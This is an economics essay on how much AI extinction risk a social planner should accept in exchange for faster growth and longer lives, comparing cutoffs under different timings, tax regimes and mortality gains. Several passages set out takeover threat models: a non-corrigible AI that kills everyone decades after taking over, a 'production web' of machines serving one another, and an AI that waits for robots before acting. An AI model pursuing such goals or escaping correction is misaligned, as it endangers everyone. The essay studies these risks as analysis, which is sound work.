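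Trammell argues that a flat consumption tax of this kind wouldn't discourage saving in an economy where capital does all the work. But it also wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating, so he prefers a progressive tax on capital, which would slow growth. With the benchmark's numbers, the slower growth would be worth accepting. If the tax lowered growth from 10 to 8 percent but everyone shared in the remaining growth, the cutoffs would be 30 and 4.4 percent.

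The tax is harder to collect than to design, because owners can put their new investment in whichever country taxes it least. The faster capital grows, the sooner most of it ends up in low-tax countries. Trammell estimates that the low-tax country would hold twice as much of an investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, and after no more than a year at a 100 percent return. A national tax also does nothing for people in countries that own few machines, whom the planner also counts.

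The benchmark starts everyone at the same income, so it doesn't show how much it matters whether growth is shared. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen 2026) puts the top fifth of American earners' share of consumer spending at 47 to 65 percent, most likely about 59 percent. At 59 percent, they consume about three times the average and everyone else about half the average. If people start at those levels and γ = 2, the cutoff is 8.1 percent when everyone's consumption grows 10 percent a year and 0.4 percent when only the top fifth's does.

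### Growth that people would barely notice

Some extra output adds little to wellbeing even if people consume it. Computing is an example, and falling prices have kept its share of the economy small. Suppose people spend 3 percent of their budgets on computing and AI gives them a thousand times as much of it. Their total consumption, valued at the old prices, is then 31 times as large. But if computing is a poor substitute for other goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they are only about 3 percent better off.

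Official statistics update their prices, so they would show growth close to 3 percent. The risk is mistaking growth in chips, software or robots for growth in consumption. Growiec and Prettner base their figure of 20 to 30 percent on the growth of computing power, and it applies to living standards only if machines turn that power into things people want.

The supply of some things people want can't grow. Trammell expects the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Trammell and Korinek list services in which people may want a human being, such as childcare, sport, art and religion. If people always spent a fifth of their budgets on things whose supply can't grow, 10 percent growth in everything else would be worth 8 percent growth overall. That would lower the cutoffs as much as the growth-slowing tax does.

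Machines could also end up producing mostly for other machines. Growiec and Prettner cite the idea of a "production web", a network of companies that runs without people and stops serving human values. They treat this as a form of misalignment that could kill everyone. In a milder version, people would survive and GDP would grow rapidly, but human consumption would lag far behind.

Chen's "Ghost GDP" is the gap between the growth of output and the growth of total wages. The paper is a stress test, not a forecast. In its consumption equation, people spend a share of their wages and a much smaller share of their capital income. For example, if they spend 90 percent of wages and 10 percent of capital income, and labour's share of output falls from 60 to 30 percent, consumption falls from 58 to 34 percent of output. Output would then have to rise by about 70 percent to keep consumption where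 it was.

In Chen's model, when people spend less, firms lose sales and replace more workers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, investment automatically absorbs whatever people save. The difference matters to the planner because savings can raise later consumption only if they are invested. Growth models generally assume that they are, which is reasonable over decades but less so over the first few years. Chen's measure also exaggerates the loss by counting all growth in capital income as unconsumed, although owners do consume part of it and governments could tax and redistribute more.

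GDP can miss gains too. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, GDP falls by $50 although the pupil may learn just as much. GDP doesn't count free time either, and *GATE* leaves out the choice between consumption and leisure. Counting these gains doesn't change the benchmark much. If leisure and free services were worth an extra 20 percent of consumption every year, the cutoff for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 5.3 percent.

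### Longer lives

Unlike higher consumption, better health raises the cutoff about as much at γ = 3 as at γ = 2. Jones's assumption that AI would also halve mortality raised the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2 and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

At γ = 2, extra consumption can add at most 1 to the average American's yearly utility of 6, while an extra year of life adds the full 6 or 7. Mortality is part of the discount rate, so halving it from 1 to 0.5 percent a year lowers the benchmark's rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, and the weights on all future years add up to 67 instead of 50. This raises the total value of future utility by a third, including the part that money doesn't buy. Longer lives can therefore offset a risk of extinction when extra consumption can't.

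Growth has very little effect on the result. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 26 percent. The table also includes less optimistic assumptions about the medical gain. All rows except the first two combine a medical gain with 10 percent growth.

| What AI brings | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, no medical gain | 36% | 4.9% |
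| Mortality halves, growth stays at 2% | 28% | 26% |
| Mortality halves at once | 59% | 29% |
| Mortality halves after 20 years | 54% | 23% |
| Safer AI would have brought half of the fall anyway | 52% | 18% |
| People live eight years longer | 40% | 8.5% |
| Mortality halves and the birth rate falls equally | 36% | 4.9% |

Clinical trials would delay new medicines, but a twenty-year delay lowers the γ = 2 cutoff only from 29 to 23 percent, because most of the benefit goes to people living after the delay ends.

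The size of the gain matters far more. Jones gives everyone the same 1 percent chance of dying each year, which means a life expectancy of 100, and halving that chance doubles life expectancy to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age. Halving them at every age would make a 70-year-old as likely to die as a 62-year-old is now, and would add only about eight years of life. Curing cancer and heart disease would bring gains of about that size. A life expectancy of 200 would require medicine to slow ageing, and Jones offers no evidence that AI could do this, only the reasonable argument that an AI able to deliver 10 percent growth would also be good at research.

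Whether faster growth brings medical advances depends on where the growth comes from. An economy can grow very fast by building more copies of the machines it already has, without curing any disease. Growth that comes from research is a better reason to expect medical advances, though slow experiments may limit progress in biology. A modeller should therefore estimate the medical gain separately rather than infer it from the growth rate. Part of that gain may also come from AI that poses no risk of extinction. Jones points out that AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery, and a model should count the gains from such systems in its scenario without dangerous AI.

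The last row of the table depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. Lower mortality then means more people alive at every future date, and the planner counts their wellbeing as a gain. If families had fewer children as lives got longer, and the population grew no faster than before, a planner who adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date would count no benefit from longer lives.

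Jones answered the worry with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. But the population also doubles in that example, so it doesn't settle the matter. A better defence is that people alive today would want the extra years for themselves, whatever happened to the birth rate. If they discount their own futures by 1 percent a year on top of the risk of dying, the result is the same 29 percent.

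When the planner is very patient, the population effect dominates. In Jones's calculation with an effective discount rate of 0.55 percent, halving mortality lowers the rate to 0.05 percent, and the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises from 3.1 to 91 percent. Half a point of extra population growth makes the population about 150 times as large after a thousand years. Most of the value comes from those additional people, so the result mainly reflects how one values a larger population and has almost nothing to do with medicine or economic growth.

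## What changes if the danger comes before the gains?

Nearly every benchmark cutoff so far is calculated with the extinction risk and the faster growth starting at the same time. Jones did this in 2023 to keep the algebra simple, and Growiec and Prettner start both when AI takes over. In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that the gains could come decades after the danger.

### Breaking a chain is easier than strengthening it

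Jones's argument uses the same weak links that make growth slow to build. In a podcast interview written up by McDowell (2026), he describes a chain of 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong does little good, but breaking any one ruins the chain. His examples include the $25 rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, supply chains during Covid-19, and chipmakers' dependence on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

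Jones and Tonetti's production formula shows how lopsided this is. Take a task that accounts for 2 percent of GDP, as software does, and suppose either AI makes it infinitely productive or an attack destroys part of its output.

| What happens to the task | GDP, σ = 0.3 | GDP, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output becomes infinite | +0.9% | +2% |
| Output falls by half | −3.3% | −2% |
| Output falls by 90% | −51% | −15% |
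| Output falls by 99% | −95% | −66% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, losing nine-tenths of the economy's software would do more than fifty times as much harm as unlimited free software would do good. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs the damage or finds a way around it, so it describes the first weeks after an attack better than the following years.

They are also losses of income, while the benchmark concerns extinction. If consumption halved for a year and then recovered, the planner would consider that about as bad as a 0.2 percent chance of extinction under log utility, or 0.3 percent at γ = 2, leaving aside any deaths. So of Jones's two examples, a hacked financial system matters much less in the model than a hacked virology lab.

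In a talk whose transcript the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones separates two ways AI could kill everyone. A bad actor could use it to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or AI could itself become a more powerful rival, which Jones compares to an alien spaceship approaching Earth. The first danger needs AI that is excellent at one kind of work, so it could arrive before AI has changed the economy much. On the podcast, Jones said that AI able to match the best software engineers at everything on a computer is either here or less than five years away, but that faster growth might not show up for about 75 years.

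The blog Future Economist summarises his view as "delayed benefits, immediate harms". Princeton's summary of Jones and Tonetti's lecture is more hopeful about the 75 years, suggesting that humanity may have time to deal with existential risk. That is true of dangers that arrive with full automation, but the delay gives no extra time to deal with a virus that a chatbot could help someone design next year.

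### What waiting does to the cutoff

Suppose the planner takes the extinction risk today, but growth stays at 2 percent for *T* years before jumping to 10 percent. The benchmark's welfare gain from AI is then

$$\text{Gain}_{\gamma=1} = 200\,e^{-0.02T} \qquad\qquad \text{Gain}_{\gamma=2} = 16.7\,e^{-0.04T}$$

and the cutoff is again the gain divided by the sum of the gain and welfare without AI. With a 20-year wait, the cutoffs are 27.7 percent under log utility and 2.3 percent at γ = 2. With a 50-year wait, they are 17.4 and 0.7 percent.

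Delay shrinks the gain from AI twice as fast for the γ = 2 planner as for the log-utility planner. Discounting lowers the gain's value by 2 percent a year for both. At γ = 2, ordinary growth lowers it by another 2 percent a year, because people who are already richer when AI's growth begins benefit less from it. The gain halves with every 35 years of delay under log utility and every 17 years at γ = 2. The delay does not change the value of what the planner risks today.

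The table compares this order with the others, with 10 percent growth in every case. Where growth comes first, the assumption is that nobody can switch AI off before the danger arrives.

| Order of events | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth now, risk in year 50 | 68% | 12.9% |
| Growth now, risk in year 20 | 46% | 7.1% |
| Both now | 36% | 4.9% |
| Both in year 20 | 35% | 3.2% |
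| Risk now, growth in year 20 | 27.7% | 2.3% |
| Risk now, growth in year 50 | 17.4% | 0.7% |

At γ = 2, the order of events matters more than the growth rate. Going from the last row to the first multiplies the cutoff by almost 19, while going from 3 percent growth to infinite consumption multiplies it by less than five. A planner with γ = 2 would accept a 3 percent risk if the growth came at once, or if both the risk and the growth came in year 20, but not if the risk came now and the growth came in year 20.

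The cutoffs for year 20 are the same whether the planner sets them then or today, because the first twenty years are identical with and without AI. They are lower than the cutoffs for "both now" because people will be about 50 percent richer by then and have more to lose. They are higher than the cutoffs for taking the risk early, so a planner who could delay the danger until the growth began would do so. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones cites a related result by Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that slower adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its damage is irreversible.

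On the podcast, Jones described a 75-year wait before growth reaches 30 percent a year. The cutoffs in that case are 31 percent under log utility and 0.3 percent at γ = 2. This calculation leaves out the small gains along the way, which reach 38 percent of income by 2080 in the business version of Jones's May 2026 slides. The gains up to 2080 would by themselves justify a risk of about 0.9 percent today under log utility and 0.5 percent at γ = 2. The γ = 2 planner therefore values half a century of barely noticeable gains more than the later growth explosion.

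The wait for the gains matters less to anyone who expects 30 percent growth by 2040, as Bayesian Investor does. Under that forecast, the cutoff for a risk taken today is still 3.7 percent when γ = 2.

### Growth first, extinction later

Growiec and Prettner study the opposite order. An AI that takes over with good goals could still cause extinction much later if it is not corrigible, meaning it does not correct its goals as circumstances change. In one of their examples, the AI aims to provide everything people consume, but its designers forgot to include some necessity, such as breathable air. People would be safe until the AI discovered how to produce everything else without it. In another, people come to depend on machines that only the AI can maintain, and then the AI stops working.

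In the simplest version, extinction is certain and only its date is unknown. With 30 percent growth, γ at 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The growth rate changes this minimum only slightly, to 228 years at 5 percent growth and 194 years at 40 percent. Under log utility, the minimum is 42 years with 30 percent growth and 92 years with 5 percent.

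The 196 years contain almost the same information as the 0.28 percent cutoff that Growiec and Prettner found for immediate extinction. When fast growth has brought people close to the upper limit of wellbeing, the earliest acceptable date is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta^*)}{\rho} = \frac{\ln(1/0.0028)}{0.03} \approx 196 \text{ years}$$

where δ* is the cutoff for immediate extinction and ρ is the discount rate. At 3 percent, everything that happens after year 196 carries 0.28 percent of the total weight, so losing all of it costs as much as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything today.

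Their subsistence level of about a dollar a year is unrealistic, but it affects the date less than it affects the cutoff. Raising it to $1,000 multiplies the cutoff by more than thirty, but only brings the date forward to about 81 years. The benchmark with 30 percent growth gives 139 years at γ = 2 and 45 years under log utility.

The planner accepts certain extinction in 139 years because, at a 2 percent discount rate, people alive then count for about 6 percent as much as people alive now. Many readers will see that as a reason to reject the discount rate. In Growiec and Prettner's own results, a rate of 0.2 percent moves the date from 196 years to more than 3,500, and with no discounting the planner never accepts extinction.

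Their next version makes the later extinction uncertain. The takeover brings a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, plus some chance that the AI is not corrigible and kills everyone in year 50. The planner with γ of 1.5 tolerates up to a 1.2 percent chance that the AI is not corrigible. This is about four times the tolerable risk of immediate extinction, because the later extinction is discounted at 3 percent a year for 50 years.

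### Risk that rises with consumption

Growth could itself create the danger, through pollution, new weapons or changes to society that people can't adapt to. In Growiec and Prettner's first model of this, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption:

$$m(t) = \varepsilon \log C(t)$$

When consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year, so extinction is eventually certain and faster growth brings it sooner. Under log utility, with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts values of ε up to 0.00087. That upper limit implies a hazard of 0.9 percent a year at the start, given Growiec and Prettner's assumption about how far above subsistence people live, and the hazard then rises by about 0.026 percentage points every year.

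For γ of 1.5 they summarise the answer as "never", but they specify in the note to their table that the planner refuses unless ε is extremely close to zero. Recalculating from their formulas gives a limit on ε of about 0.000004, or a hazard that starts at about 1 in 23,000 a year. In a second model, where the hazard levels off as people get richer, the planner accepts at most about 1 in 11,000 a year.

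The same effect appears in the benchmark if the hazard is zero today and grows only as consumption does. At 10 percent growth, the log planner accepts a hazard that rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a year, which brings it to 1 percent a year after 50 years. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a rise only a tenth as fast.

Other economists think growth could make people safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face large risks but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. Faster growth would then get people through this period sooner. Growiec and Prettner reply that an AI whose goals were fixed before the danger became clear might not spend anything on safety.

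The order of events is a problem for the time-of-perils argument too. If the danger comes before AI makes people rich, they must pay for safety out of today's incomes. Jones's 2025 paper models this case as a one-time risk that arrives five to twenty years from now. In most of his simulations, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, and the optimal amount averages over 8 percent, even though he gives no weight to future generations.

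### Are growth and danger linked?

A table of cutoffs makes it easy to vary the growth rate while holding the risk fixed, but doing so treats the two as unrelated. Jones suspects they are linked. "Maybe those two things go together," he said in Dave Gilson's 2024 article for Stanford's business school.

In Growiec and Prettner's framework, explosive growth and extinction both require an AI takeover, so the gains and the danger might arrive together. Their decision tree has separate probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it fails to correct them later.

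This affects which risk estimate to compare with a growth figure. In one of their illustrations, all four probabilities are 50 percent and the overall risk of doom is 19 percent. In another, transformative AI is certain, takeover has an 80 percent chance, each of the two failures has a 10 percent chance, and the overall risk is 15 percent. These overall risks are similar, but the risk once AI has taken over is 75 percent in the first illustration and 19 percent in the second. Since the fast growth happens only after a takeover, the planner should compare the cutoff with the risk after takeover.

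The table pairs a modest and a fast growth rate with a low and a high risk, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and Ord's 10 percent.

| Growth with AI | Extinction risk | Decision, γ = 1 | Decision, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.38% | accept | accept |
| 3% | 10% | refuse | refuse |
| 30% | 0.38% | accept | accept |
| 30% | 10% | accept | refuse |

If AI's power determines both growth and danger, only the first and last rows are believable. In those rows, the planner with γ = 2 accepts the modest AI and rejects the powerful one, even though the powerful AI has a much higher cutoff.

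Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of growth above 2 percent adds a percentage point of extinction risk. At γ = 2, the planner would choose growth of about 3.5 percent with a risk of 1.5 percent. This planner would refuse anything faster than about 5.4 percent, so a more optimistic growth forecast can now lead to rejecting AI. Under log utility, the planner would choose 45 percent growth with a 43 percent chance of extinction.

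The weak-link argument complicates this pairing. An AI that is superb at hacking or biology but can't run a factory or a hospital would bring slow growth and serious danger together, as in the table's second row, where both planners refuse. Growth and danger both depend on the AI's ability, but they may follow it with different delays. A modeller could therefore forecast ability first, then estimate how long growth and danger would each take to follow, instead of choosing a growth rate and a risk separately.

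### Early benefits and late dangers

Some benefits don't require robots in every workplace and could also come early. The most valuable of these for the planner are medical. Conversable Economist points out that AI is good at drawing on a vast body of knowledge to suggest answers to well-defined problems, which could help researchers working on cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's.

Even modest medical gains would make up for a long wait for growth. If the planner takes the risk today and 10 percent growth begins in year 50, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 0.7 percent. If AI also added eight years to people's lives from year 20, the cutoff would be 3.3 percent. If it instead halved mortality from year 20, the cutoff would be 20 percent. These higher cutoffs apply only if the medical advances require the dangerous AI, and many may not.

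Catastrophe could also take longer than Jones's argument suggests, because harmful projects have weak links too. Someone who wants to release a deadly virus must make it as well as design it. If an amateur succeeds at the laboratory work one time in a hundred, even perfect design advice can't raise the chance of success above 1 percent. But if a hundred people tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. Jones made a similar point in the San Francisco Fed talk, where he said nuclear weapons were manageable because so few people had them, and asked what would happen if 8 billion people each had a red button.

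The reply works better against the danger of AI acting on its own. An AI that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon lose the electricity and hardware it runs on. If its goals required it to keep running, it would have a reason to wait for roughly the same robots that the economy needs for explosive growth. A human attacker can act without robots and may not care what happens afterwards. It therefore makes sense to model misuse as an early risk and AI takeover as one that arrives with the fast growth.

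An early extinction risk lowers the later risk that the planner can accept. Suppose that developing AI brings a 1 percent extinction risk from misuse today and a second extinction risk in year 20, when growth jumps to 10 percent. At γ = 2, the planner should start only if the second risk is below 1.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent without the early risk. Under log utility, the limit falls only from 35 to 34 percent.

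But a planner who has survived to year 20 no longer has reason to count the 1 percent, so at γ = 2 the limit returns to 3.2 percent. If the second risk turned out to be 2.5 percent, the planner would go ahead in year 20 with a project they would never have begun had they known the size of that risk at the start.
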